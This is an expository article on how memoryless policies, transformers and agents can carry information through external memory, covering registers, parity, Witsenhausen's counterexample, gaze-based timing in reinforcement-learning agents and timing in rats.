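# How sequential models and agents can remember without internal state

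## Memory, state and the loop between a system and its inputs

A system has memory when its behaviour depends on a past event that its present input would not reveal by itself. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees has no memory, because the current temperature alone determines what it does. If the heating also may not start twice within ten minutes, the thermostat needs memory, because whether it should start the heating at a given temperature now depends on when it last did so. Some trace of the last start has to persist for those ten minutes.

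The definition doesn't specify where that something is. In the thermostat it would be a timer inside the case. People often use things outside their heads, and Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, give the examples of a folded page, a string tied around a finger and a trail of footprints in the snow. A reader who folds the corner of a page can forget the page number and still open the book at the right place. An artificial system can work the same way even if nothing inside it lasts from one step to the next, because its actions at one step change its later inputs. Language models write their answers in this way.

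### Policies and networks

Much of the exact work on this subject uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, such as a camera image or a single bit, and chooses an *action*. The *history* is the sequence of all observations and actions so far, and the *policy* is the rule that picks the action. A policy may use the whole history or a summary of it, but a *memoryless policy* chooses each action from the current observation alone, possibly with fresh randomness.

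A memoryless policy can do as well as any other if the observation shows everything relevant about the situation. Otherwise, the problem is *partially observable* (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP). *The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small game. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid and has to reach a cookie, but a force turns nine out of ten upward moves into downward ones. A button switches the force off. The agent cannot see whether the force is on, so on the same square it should sometimes head for the button and sometimes for the cookie, and no memoryless policy plays the game optimally. A memoryless policy can play optimally if the agent has a single bit that it can write and later see.

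Either a feedforward or a recurrent network can implement a policy. A *feedforward network* passes each input through a fixed series of layers to an output and keeps nothing for the next input. A *recurrent network* feeds some of its own values back in at the next step, so its new state depends on the old state and the new input. These carried-over values, which the network does not recompute from its current input, are its *internal state*.

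The best-known recurrent network is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber developed in the 1990s. At its centre is the cell, a number that the network keeps from step to step (in practice there are many cells side by side). The update, which Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, give in symbols, is in words:

new cell value = forget gate × old cell value + input gate × candidate value

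Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and its own previous output. The cell holds its value for as long as the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0. If the two are reversed, the candidate value replaces it. A third gate, the output gate, sets how much of the cell's content the rest of the network receives. Recurrent networks learn from an error signal that tended to fade over long gaps, and this design addressed that problem. *Understanding LSTM* (2019) reports that an LSTM can learn to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps. However, Pöppel and colleagues point out that everything the network keeps has to fit into the few numbers its cells hold, and that an LSTM is poor at revising a stored value when a better one turns up.

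A *transformer*, the kind of network behind most current language models, is feedforward. It reads a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its layers combine information from different positions in the sequence by an operation called attention. Its output is a probability for each possible next token. The standard formula, as in *RecycleGPT* (2023), builds the probability of a whole text out of such steps:

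P(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A model that takes its own earlier outputs as input is *autoregressive*. The tokens it can take into account at one step make up its *context window*. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) contrasts recurrent networks, which filter information as it arrives and compress it into a state of limited size, with transformers, which keep the whole history available and can often put off choosing what is relevant until they need it. Practical systems save intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, but the model could recompute them from the text.

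Recurrent and autoregressive networks differ in how much information they pass from one step to the next. Zhang, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought ≃ Recurrent*, define recurrence as passing on the full hidden state and autoregression as passing on only the token derived from it, which usually holds less. Their example is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A system can continue the sequence forever if it passes on the last two numbers. But if it passes on only whether the latest number exceeds 1,000, it may have to start again from the beginning to answer the same question about the next one.

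### The loop in equations

Write x for the state of the world outside the system, o for what the system observes and a for its action. One turn of the loop is then:

o = g(x)

a = π(o)

x′ = f(x, a)

The function g is the sensor, which usually shows only part of x. The policy π picks the action, and f gives the next state of the world, x′. Here π is memoryless. Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

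x′ = f(x, π(g(x))),

and the right-hand side contains nothing but x. The loop as a whole is therefore a system with a state, namely x, even though π has none. An action changes x, the changed x produces a different observation some steps later, and π responds to that observation. Information about the past that sits outside the system and reaches it again through its input in this way is *external memory*.

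The stateless loop is a special case of a loop in which the robot has an internal state. In *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023) add an internal state ι to the external state x. Each observation o updates the internal state by ι′ = φ(ι, o), and the policy acts on ι′. The starting values of ι and x determine a single path for the pair, and random disturbances can be included as extra inputs. In *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies*, Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues (2025) treat the memoryless robot as the case in which the internal state is just the latest observation, so each new observation replaces the last.

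The world always has a state, but a memoryless policy can use it as memory only if its actions leave a difference in x that matters for the task and that difference later affects the output of g.

### A worked example: odd or even

In the parity task, a system receives bits one at a time and must output, after each bit, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. This is a good test case because the answer depends on every bit since the start, but the system needs to keep only one bit of information.

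| Step | Bit | Previous answer | Correct answer | Lamp before | Switch | Lamp after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | even (at the start) | odd | off | press | on |
| 2 | 0 | odd | odd | on | leave | on |
| 3 | 1 | odd | even | on | press | off |
| 4 | 1 | even | odd | off | press | on |

A rule that sees only the current bit cannot always be right. At steps 1 and 3 the bit is 1, but the correct answers are "odd" and "even". A deterministic rule gives the same answer both times, so it gets one of them wrong. A random rule that says "odd" with probability q whenever it sees a 1 is right with probability q at step 1 and 1 − q at step 3, and these cannot both be 1. If the bits are fair coin tosses, then from the second bit on, odd and even are equally likely whatever the current bit is, so every rule of this kind is right half the time.

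One stored bit fixes this. The bit starts at 0, flips whenever a 1 arrives, and stays the same whenever a 0 arrives, so its value is always the answer. Recurrent networks can learn to do this from examples. van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained such networks on short sequences and found that, with enough training data, the error also went to zero on much longer ones, in tests of up to 10,000 bits. They followed one network with 100 units, trained on all sequences of up to ten bits. At first the network developed a separate internal state for each sequence. Then states began to merge, until a finite set remained and the network worked at every length. In all 103,460 pairs of states that merged, the two states agreed on all possible future answers. The network had stopped distinguishing between past inputs when the difference couldn't affect later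 answers, which is true of almost all differences in the parity task.

The stateless rule can answer correctly indefinitely if its observation includes its previous answer alongside the current bit, with "even" as the previous answer at the first step. The rule repeats the previous answer if the bit is 0 and gives the opposite if the bit is 1. This is a table with four entries and no state, so the pair "1, odd" produces "even" at step 3 and would also produce it at step 3,000. The surroundings only have to copy each answer into the next observation.

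A lamp works too. The system sees the lamp and the bit, and whenever the bit is 1, it presses a switch that toggles the lamp. The lamp is then on exactly when the count of 1s is odd, as the last column of the table shows. If the system has to answer before the lamp changes, it combines the lamp and the bit using the same four-entry table. If it can look again after pressing the switch, it only has to report what it sees. The lamp is a *register*, a part of the surroundings with a fixed number of values that an agent can set by acting and see later.

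If the lamp is in another room but the switch is still within reach, the loop still tracks the count and x contains the right answer at every step, but the system has to guess again because g no longer shows it that answer. Anyone who walks past can also flip the lamp, which they could not do to a private bit, and every later answer is then wrong until a second stray flip cancels the first.

A transformer with all the bits in its context window can also recount them from the beginning at every step. Recounting is harder than it looks for a network with a fixed number of layers. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that, for a class of tasks that includes parity, the number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of the sequence length, and that this much growth is enough. A model can also write down intermediate results for its own use before giving the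 final answer, which is called a *chain of thought*. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) contains a proof that standard training can produce a one-layer transformer that solves parity this way.

### Weights, carried information and computation

In *Memory for Large Language Models*, Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers use the word "memory" ambiguously for quite different mechanisms. Martin and colleagues list some of its meanings in reinforcement learning alone, including an agent's dependence on the past, the capacity of its internal state, its store of old training examples and any learnable parameter.

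*Learned weights* are the numbers that training sets and that normally stay fixed during a run. They store what is the same in every run, such as the rule that a 1 flips the answer. *Carried information* is what differs between runs with different pasts, such as whether the lamp is on. The *computation* is the step that turns old carried information into new, and it need not happen where the information is stored. When the system sees its own previous answer, the policy does the flipping and the surroundings only copy the result, whereas with the lamp, the switch does the flipping. Designers of language-model agents build in this separation deliberately. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent with a store M, a function that reads from it and another that updates it. The update may summarise, resolve contradictions or delete.

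Two experiments show that a network can carry useful information through untrained recurrent weights, provided that a later layer learns to read it. Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained agents to watch a time interval of between 10 and 100 video frames and then wait for the same length of time before acting. In one agent they froze the LSTM at its random starting weights and trained only the rest of the network. It learned the task as well as an agent with a fully trainable LSTM. *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a network with an untrained recurrent part could learn parity when its final layer was trained on as few as two examples.

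The distinction also affects how to read results about external memory. When Martin and colleagues report that a visible path reduces the memory an agent needs to find its way, they measure memory by the number of learnable weights. With or without the path, their agents act only on the current observation and keep no internal state during a run. The path reduces how much the agent has to learn, which is a different quantity from the one bit in the parity task.

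### Two carriers outside the system

A system without internal state can carry information in two main places, one of which is its surroundings. Deverett and colleagues also trained a purely feedforward agent on the timing task, and it learned to reproduce the intervals, more slowly and less precisely than the recurrent one. It did this by moving its gaze across the screen along a set path, so the position of its gaze showed how much time had passed.

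The other carrier is the text that a model generates, and the same loop equations describe it. The state x is the text so far, the action a is the next token, f appends the token, and g returns the part of the text that fits in the model's context window. Text is a more orderly store than a lamp or a gaze position because appending a token leaves the earlier ones unchanged, and it can hold far more than one bit. A mark in the surroundings may fade or be visible from only one spot, and other agents may change it. But in a long enough run, the text outgrows the fixed window, and the model can no longer see what the early tokens said unless something copies their content forward.

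## When memory outside a system can replace an internal state

### What a memoryless policy loses

An agent with no internal or external memory can do arbitrarily badly. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, prove this with a world of two states that look the same. Action A always leads to state a, and action B to state b. The agent gains R whenever it changes state and loses R whenever it stays in the same state.

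An agent that could see the state would change it every time. A fixed memoryless rule only ever gets one observation, so it has to repeat the same action forever. At best it gains R once and then loses R at every later step. If a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value, with γ between 0 and 1, the totals are

seeing the state: R / (1 − γ)

best fixed rule: R − γR / (1 − γ)

and the difference is 2γR / (1 − γ), which grows without limit as R grows. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the totals are 10 and −8.

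Choosing between A and B by coin toss at every step does better than any fixed rule. On average, half the tosses change the state and half don't, so the expected total is 0. This can't happen in a fully observable problem, where some deterministic policy is always optimal. But an agent that alternates A and B does much better than the coin. It loses R at most once, on the first step, and gains R on every later step, for a total of at least 8. To alternate, it needs only one bit of information to identify its last action.

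The best memoryless policy is also hard to find. Michael Littman proved in 1994 that this problem is NP-hard, as Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling noted in *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999). No known algorithm solves every NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists think none exists. With 4 actions and 20 observations, there are about a trillion fixed rules. In a fully observable problem, an algorithm can improve the choice in one state at a time. Under partial observability, a new choice at one observation also changes how likely each hidden state is at the other observations, so their best actions may change too. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011) list similar hardness results for most versions of the problem of optimising a controller under partial observability.

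These are worst cases, and Peshkin and colleagues point out that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable problems. But such policies fail at some quite ordinary tasks. Kaelbling's (1996) survey of reinforcement learning describes an agent that, under any deterministic memoryless policy, takes an infinite number of steps on average to reach a printer.

### A register in place of an internal state

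Suppose a controller with k possible internal states follows the update rule from earlier, ι′ = φ(ι, o), and then takes the action α(ι′). Now remove the internal state and put a register with k values in the surroundings. A memoryless policy sees o and the register's value r, and computes

w = φ(r, o)

a = α(w)

The policy writes w to the register and takes action a. If the register starts at the controller's initial internal state, the policy copies the controller exactly.

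The proof is by induction over the steps. Suppose that at the start of some step the world is in the same state x in both systems, and that r = ι. Both systems then receive the same observation o = g(x), compute the same value φ(ι, o) and take the same action a, so the world moves to the same next state f(x, a). The controller and the register now both store φ(ι, o), so the two systems match again at the start of the next step. Since they match at the first step, they match at every step. If φ, α or the world involves chance, we can give both systems the same random draws and the argument still holds, so every course of events has the same probability in both.

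Conversely, a controller with k internal states can store the register's value internally. A k-valued register and k internal states therefore allow exactly the same behaviours, and either requires log₂ k bits, rounded up.

How large k has to be depends on the problem. An optimal policy needs the past only to work out how probable each state of the world is now. These probabilities together are the *belief state*. Toro Icarte and colleagues call an external memory sufficiently expressive if the agent can write to it in such a way that two histories with the same last observation but different belief states never leave the same memory contents. They prove that k bits are enough if

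k ≥ ⌈log₂ |O|⌉ + ⌈log₂ |A|⌉ + ⌈log₂ u⌉

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, |O| and |A| are the numbers of observations and actions, and u is the largest number of belief states that can go with any one observation. The agent has to write before the next observation arrives, so it stores what it will need to compute the next belief: its current observation, action and belief state. This is a generous allowance. The cookie game needs only one bit. In a problem with infinitely many belief states, on the other hand, the formula gives no guarantee for any finite number of bits.

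### One bit for a cart

The load-unload problem of Peshkin and colleagues is about the smallest task in which such a register makes a difference. A cart starts at a place called Unload, drives along a track to a place called Load, and has to come back. It cannot see whether it is carrying anything, so each point in between looks the same on the way out and on the way back. One external bit solves the problem:

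| Location | Bit | Move | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unload | either | right | 1 |
| In between | 1 | right | 1 |
| Load | either | left | 0 |
| In between | 0 | left | 0 |

With five locations, the round trip takes eight moves with the bit. Without it, no fixed rule can complete the trip, because the cart has to pass each of the three middle locations in both directions. A random rule eventually can. If a fair coin toss decides the direction at each middle location, the cart needs on average 1 move to cross the first gap, 3 for the second, 5 for the third and 7 for the fourth, or 16 moves each way and 32 in total. A biased coin speeds up one leg but slows down the other by more. In general, a track with n gaps takes 2n moves with the bit and an average of 2n² with a fair coin instead.

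The proof of the replacement result relies on four properties of the register: the agent can write to it, its value persists, the agent can read it when needed, and writing to it doesn't spoil the task. The cart can fail if any one of them is missing.

The agent must be able to write each of the k values to the register whenever the controller would switch to the corresponding state. If the bit is stuck, the cart is back to 32 moves. A paper ticket that the cart can punch but not mend has two values, but it is enough for only one round trip. The cart goes right if the ticket has no hole and left if it has one. On the second trip the hole is still there, so the cart turns back as soon as it has left Unload.

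*Persistence.* Suppose the bit flips by itself with a probability of 10% on each move. The chance that it lasts eight moves without a flip is only 43%. However, a flip just sends the cart the wrong way until it reaches one of the ends, where it writes the bit again, so the cart loses some time and recovers. Flips do much more harm in the parity task from earlier, because each new value there depends on the old one and nothing resets it.

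The system must be able to read the register whenever its choice of action, or of the next value to write, depends on what the register holds. The cart needs this only at the middle locations, so a lamp visible only from there would work. A lamp visible only from Load and Unload would be useless even though it always held the right value, because at those ends the location alone determines the move.

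In the proof, writing is harmless because the world moves to the same next state whether or not the agent writes. Suppose instead that the cart can leave a mark only by dropping its load on the track. The mark is durable and easy to see, but making it means the cart returns without its load.

The drawbacks of replacing an internal state with external memory depend partly on design. Peshkin and colleagues describe two ways to give an agent memory bits. If writing is a separate action, each write takes a step, but the design adds only a few actions. If the agent writes and moves at the same time, it loses no steps, but L bits multiply the number of actions by 2ᴸ. They usually prefer separate writes because the number of actions grows so quickly in the second design. A policy with separate writes does not exactly reproduce a controller with internal state, since it takes more steps to do the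 same thing.

### How much of the past an action can reflect

The requirement that the register be visible has a quantitative version. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y on average. Let h be everything that happened before the current observation o. A memoryless policy chooses its action a from o alone, possibly with fresh randomness, so once o is known, a carries no further information about h. In symbols, I(a; h | o) = 0. The information that a and o together carry about h can be split up in two ways:

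I(a, o; h) = I(o; h) + I(a; h | o) = I(o; h)

I(a, o; h) = I(a; h) + I(o; h | a) ≥ I(a; h)

Therefore

I(action; history) ≤ I(observation; history).

In the parity task with fair coin tosses, the right-hand side is zero for a rule that uses only the current bit, so the rule can do no better than chance. Adding a visible register with k values raises the right-hand side by at most log₂ k bits.

The bound holds for a single action. Over many steps, an agent can look at different parts of its surroundings and so use far more stored information than fits into one observation. The randomness also has to be fresh at each step, because a pseudo-random number generator whose seed carries over between steps is an internal state, which an agent could in principle use to keep track of time.

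### Learning to use a register

Trial and error may not find a good policy even when one exists. Peshkin and colleagues tested this with tasks that needed one bit of memory. They added the bit to the agent's observation and gave the agent two extra actions, one to set the bit and one to clear it. They called the approach stigmergic, a term biologists use for insects whose work leaves traces that guide their later work.

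The two learning algorithms compared, SARSA(1) and VAPS(1), both make adjustments only after a whole trial ends. SARSA(1) shifts the estimated value of every choice in the trial towards the reward that followed it. VAPS(1) adjusts a choice according to how much more often the agent made it than expected under its policy, so unusual choices get more of the credit or blame.

SARSA(1) and VAPS(1) both easily solved a three-location version of the cart problem and a maze with 11 states but only 6 different observations. On the five-location track, Peshkin and colleagues ran each algorithm 50 times for 1,000 trials. Most runs settled at the optimal length of nine steps (eight moves and one write), though a few reached it and then got worse. The last task had a second loading place where the cart got a punishment instead of a reward. VAPS(1) still came close to the optimum consistently, but SARSA(1)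 did not. Even under a good policy, the agent sometimes picked up the wrong load while exploring. SARSA(1) then lowered the value of every choice in the trial, whereas VAPS(1) mostly penalized the choice that had led to the punishment.

These are tiny problems, and the method did not scale well to bigger ones. Toro Icarte and colleagues took up the idea again in 2020 and argued that the trouble was the kind of memory. They define a *memory-augmented environment* as a partially observable problem joined to a memory module. The module consists of a set of memory states, a set of write actions, a rule for the next memory state and a rule for the first one. At each step the agent sees the pair (o, m) of observation and memory state, and picks a pair (a, w) of ordinary action and write action. The two happen at once, so writing costs no time. The modules they compared differ in what the agent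 can put into them:

| Memory | What it holds | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Bk | k bits | the value of every bit |
| Kk | the last k observations | nothing |
| Ok | k earlier observations | whether to add the current one |
| OAk | k earlier pairs of observation and action | whether to add the current pair |

In Kk and Ok memories, a new entry pushes out the oldest. A Kk memory is enough only if nothing older than its k observations matters. An Ok memory can keep an observation for as long as the agent adds nothing new.

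The main experiments used the learning algorithm PPO, with 30 runs for each combination of task and memory. In two tasks, the agent moved between three rooms through a hallway. In one, a button made a cookie appear at random in one of two rooms, and in the other, the agent had to fetch keys for two doors. In the hallway, the agent got identical observations for long stretches, and the right move depended on what it had seen earlier. Agents with O6 and OA6 memories solved these tasks, while agents with an LSTM did no better than random agents. In two other tasks, the agent saw only 3 by 3 cells of a small grid world at a time. In one, it had to open a red door before a blue one, and in the other, it had to remember an object and walk to the matching one. The O3 and OA3 agents reached good solutions in every run, but around half of the LSTM runs ended with poor policies.

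Results were more mixed on the video games Pong and Seaquest, where a single frame shows almost everything. The O3 agent did about as well as the K3 agent in Pong and better than the LSTM in Seaquest, but OA3 did badly when trained with PPO. Training with an Ok memory was 1.06 to 9.85 times as fast as training an LSTM on CPUs, and 1.71 to 2.94 times as fast on GPUs.

External memory is not necessarily easier to learn to use than internal memory. In the cookie game, two standard algorithms failed to solve the task consistently with a single external bit, although one bit is enough in principle. An agent with bit memory must first learn its own encoding, as an LSTM must, whereas O and OA memories store whole observations unchanged.

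### Why a sufficient register can be hard to learn to use

Memory bits let an agent record something that hasn't happened. In the cookie game, the agent should set its bit when it has pressed the button that turns off the force, but it can also set the bit before it has gone near the button. It then observes the same thing as after a real press, so an algorithm that judges an action by the value of the next observation will give the premature write a high score. An Ok memory prevents this because the agent can only store things it has observed.

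Consider, for example, a three-step task in which every state looks the same and the agent gets a reward of 1 only if it performs actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order. An OA1 memory, which holds the last saved action, is enough: the agent does 1 if the memory is empty, 2 if it contains 1, and 3 if it contains 2. Under this policy, starting with action 1 has a value of γ², where γ is the discount factor, because the reward comes two steps later. Starting with action 2 and saving it has a true value of zero, because the order is already wrong. But the memory then contains 2, and in the agent's experience the reward is one step away whenever the memory contains 2. An algorithm that estimates values one step at a time therefore gives the wrong action a value of γ, which is more than γ². With γ = 0.9, the wrong action gets 0.9 and the right one 0.81, so the algorithm abandons the optimal policy. Toro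 Icarte and colleagues observed one such algorithm, Q-learning, switch back and forth between an optimal policy and one that earned no reward.

An algorithm that waits for the actual outcome avoids this error, which fits Peshkin and colleagues' finding that both of their algorithms worked best when set to wait. In the cookie game, crediting actions with the rewards of the next 20 steps instead of the next 5 helped a lot.

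Even with accurate values, a learner can settle on a worse sequence of actions. Toro Icarte and colleagues constructed a task with two steps and four actions, 0 to 3. The best sequence is 0 then 2, which earns a reward of 1, while 1 then 3 earns 0.75. Taking action 2 second earns −0.5 if the first action was 1, and −5 if it was 2 or 3. A learner that starts out choosing at random also writes to memory at random, so at first it can't tell from the memory which action came first. At the second step, action 2 is then worth (1 − 0.5 − 5 − 5) / 4 = −2.375 on average, and action 3 is worth 0.5625. The learner moves away from action 2, and then has no reason to start with action 0 or to record that it did. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a standard method of gradual improvement ends up at 1 then 3 in this task, even if it has the exact value of every choice and any number of bits of memory.

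The difficulty is that writing a record helps only if the record means something and the policy responds to it. With an OA1 memory, a saved entry identifies the first action right from the beginning, and the same method found the best sequence. But in another variant of the task, the method got stuck with an OA1 memory, and a larger memory fixed the problem.

### When one action has to do the task and leave the message

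In all of these examples, writing takes at most one step. Often, though, an agent can write only on the thing it is supposed to control. Hans Witsenhausen published the classic problem of this type in 1968. It has two stages, and control theorists usually describe it with two controllers, but a single controller that forgets what it saw at the first stage faces the same problem.

The world starts at a random number X₀, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees X₀ exactly and adds a correction, which gives X₁ = X₀ + γ₁(X₀). The second controller sees only Y = X₁ + W, where the noise W has standard deviation 1, and subtracts its estimate, which leaves X₂ = X₁ − γ₂(Y). The aim is to minimise the expected cost

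J = E[ k² γ₁(X₀)² + X₂² ].

Here k is the penalty for acting at the first stage, not the size of a register. Acting at the second stage carries no penalty, but the second controller has only an imprecise measurement of what it has to cancel.

If the second controller could remember X₀, the first could do nothing, the second could subtract X₀, and the cost would be zero, so all of the cost comes from having no internal memory. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, explain why the usual methods fail. Dynamic programming doesn't apply because the second controller lacks the first one's observation, and the calculus of variations is awkward because the first controller's rule changes what the second observes.

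The dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is normal. When controllers remember what they have seen, linear rules are optimal for problems like this, so it was natural to expect the same here. If the first rule is linear, with X₁ = αX₀, the best response at the second stage is linear too, and the cost is

J = k²σ²(1 − α)² + α²σ² / (1 + α²σ²).

Researchers generally use k = 0.2 and σ = 5 as a benchmark, which makes k²σ² equal to 1. The lowest cost a linear rule can achieve is then 0.96, and the first controller can reach it either by leaving X₀ almost unchanged (α ≈ 0.96) or by cancelling nearly all of it (α ≈ 0.04).

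Witsenhausen's alternative was to move X₀ to +5 if it is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The second controller then only has to distinguish +5 from −5. These values are 10 apart, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 almost never causes an error, and the second-stage cost is close to zero. The first-stage cost is 0.404, and the total is less than half that of the best linear rule. A linear rule leaves X₁ spread over a continuous range, where neighbouring values are too close together for the second controller to distinguish.

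Later researchers looked for better ways to round. *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Karlsson, Gattami and colleagues, 2011) lists the costs that Bansal and Başar, Deng and Ho, and Lee, Lau and Ho had reached, along with its own. The linear rule in the first row is the one with α ≈ 0.96.

| First-stage rule | First-stage cost | Second-stage cost | Total |
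|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear rule | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.9600 |
| Two values, ±5 (Witsenhausen) | 0.4042 | 0.00002 | 0.4043 |
| Two values, about ±4 (Bansal and Başar) | 0.3634 | 0.0016 | 0.3650 |
| Deng and Ho | 0.1395 | 0.0531 | 0.1926 |
| Seven steps (Lee, Lau and Ho) | 0.1319 | 0.0354 | 0.1673 |
| Eight steps (Karlsson and colleagues) | 0.1348 | 0.0321 | 0.1669 |

With more steps, the first controller doesn't have to move X₀ as far, but the steps are closer together, so the second controller makes more mistakes. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (2020) gives the values in the seven-step solution as about 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9, so neighbouring values are separated by roughly six and a half standard deviations of the noise. Still, the exact number of steps hardly matters. Karlsson and colleagues also found a six-step solution whose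 cost differed from that of their best one only in the fifth decimal place.

Karlsson and colleagues found the steps without assuming the solution would have them. Their program improved each rule in turn, given the other, while gradually lowering the cost parameter k from 3 to 0.2. At high k, the first controller left X₀ unchanged, and the steps appeared when k reached about 0.4 to 0.6. Each step slopes slightly upwards, which saves a little of the first-stage cost. Wu and Verdú, in *Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, prove that the optimal rule is strictly increasing, so perfectly flat steps can't be optimal.

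The information bound from earlier doesn't predict which rule has the lower cost. Under the linear rule with α ≈ 0.96, the second controller's observation carries about 2.3 bits of information about X₀. Under Witsenhausen's rule it carries only about one bit, yet the cost is far lower. This is because the second controller needs to know X₁, not X₀, and the first controller has set X₁ so that one bit is enough to identify it. An agent can therefore reduce how much it later needs to remember by changing the state of the thing it controls.

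Nobody has established the lowest possible cost for the benchmark. Tseng (2019), in *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives*, attributes the lowest known cost to an algorithm from 2017. *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (2016) cites a lower bound 12.5 times smaller than the best known cost, but the bound is loose.

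Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, determined when rounding is worthwhile. If σ is at most 1/2, a linear rule is optimal for any k. For larger σ, linear rules are optimal only when k is at or above a critical value. For σ = 5, their formula puts this value at about 1.98, almost ten times the benchmark k. Below the critical value, every optimal first-stage rule is nonlinear, and Lu and Li prove that no formula from a very broad class describes one exactly. The proof rules out only exact descriptions, so simple step rules can still come very close to the optimum.

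## Memory left in the surroundings

Peshkin and colleagues built a memory bit into the cart's world and gave the cart a way to set it. Most environments have no such bit, but an agent's actions still have lasting effects, such as where it is standing, where it is looking or what it has dropped on the ground. An agent can learn to store information in these effects even if nobody planned for it to.

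### Timing with the gaze

Deverett and colleagues adapted their timing task from experiments on people and monkeys. The agent sees a simulated screen and can only shift its gaze a little at each step. A trial starts when it looks at a cross in the centre. A target appears, a red cue flashes, and after some interval a yellow cue flashes. The agent must then let the same interval pass before it looks at the target, and it gets a reward if its timing is close enough. The intervals between cues ranged from about 0.17 to 1.67 seconds, in steps of 10 frames.

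The cues only flash, so the screen looks the same after a short interval as after a long one, but an agent with an internal state can tell the intervals apart by counting. Deverett and colleagues trained two agents, each from 15 random starting points. Both had the same kind of vision network, followed by a 128-unit controller that was an LSTM in one and a feedforward network in the other.

The LSTM agents became almost perfect and could reproduce intervals that were not in their training, both inside and outside the trained range. The feedforward agents were less precise and did less well on new intervals. They also erred towards the middle of the range, waiting too long after the shortest intervals and not long enough after the longest. People and monkeys make similar errors, and a statistical model that neuroscientists had developed for them roughly fitted the feedforward agent too.

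The two agents moved their gaze quite differently. The LSTM agent kept looking near the cross during the first interval and then shifted its gaze steadily to the target. The feedforward agent began moving its gaze at the red cue, along a path that was much the same in every trial. At the yellow cue, it left this path for another that ended at the target. When the first interval was longer, both paths were longer.

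This works because the weights can hold a rule that maps each gaze position to a small movement, while the gaze itself supplies the current position. The yellow flash briefly changes the image, which is enough to push the gaze onto the second path. The two paths have to run through different parts of the screen because, wherever they crossed, the agent would see the same image in both halves of the trial and couldn't tell which interval it was timing.

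A clock of this kind should also drift. The policy picks its movements partly at random, so each step adds a small error to the position. If these errors were independent, the spread of the produced intervals would grow with the square root of their length. Deverett and colleagues found that it grew roughly as the length to the power 0.7, which is between square-root growth and the proportional growth common in animals.

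Learning the path depended on looking far enough ahead, as learning to use a bit did in the cookie game. When Deverett and colleagues computed the learning signal from chunks of 10 steps instead of 100, the feedforward agent became much worse, but the LSTM agent did not. Unlike the feedforward agent, the LSTM could still pass error signals back through its own state across all 100 steps.

Deverett and colleagues inferred from the recorded gaze paths that the agent used its gaze as a clock. They didn't test this by moving the gaze back mid-trial to see whether the agent then answered late. The inference is still fairly safe for a feedforward agent, because its action can reflect the past only through the current observation, and between the flashes only the gaze changes what it sees. The same kind of evidence is much weaker for an animal, because its brain could also be keeping time.

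### Rats that time with their movements

Deverett and colleagues compare their agent with rats from a study of motor skills. In that study, *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) trained rats to make precisely timed movements and then damaged the motor cortex, which most people would expect to control such movements. Ölveczky (2015), *neural circuits underlying motor skill learning and execution*, a set of slides by one of the researchers, gives the details. Each rat had to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. It developed its own sequence of movements to fill the gap and repeated it almost identically every time. Damage after training significantly affected only 1 of 11 rats, whereas 11 rats with earlier damage couldn't learn the task.

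The movements lasted as long as the interval, but they may not have kept the time, because a timer elsewhere in the brain could have driven them. In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022) silenced neurons running from the thalamus to the striatum, two structures below the cortex, and the learned movements broke down. So the sequence needs internal circuits, even if the body also helps with the timing.

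Safaie, Jurado-Parras and colleagues (2019) ran a better test in *The Embodied Nature of Well-Timed Behavior*, because they changed the surroundings and observed the effect on timing. Their rats did about 130 trials a day on a treadmill 90 cm long, with a reward port at the front. When the belt started, a rat had to wait 7 seconds before approaching the port. If it came early, it had to run for up to 10 seconds more.

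Most of the 54 rats in the main group stood at the front, let the belt carry them to the back wall, and then ran straight to the port. The belt moved at 10 cm per second, so the ride took up to 7 or 8 seconds, and reaching the wall was the rat's cue to run. After about 15 sessions, the rats reliably arrived just after the 7 seconds were up. The 14 rats that didn't adopt this routine arrived earlier and at more variable times.

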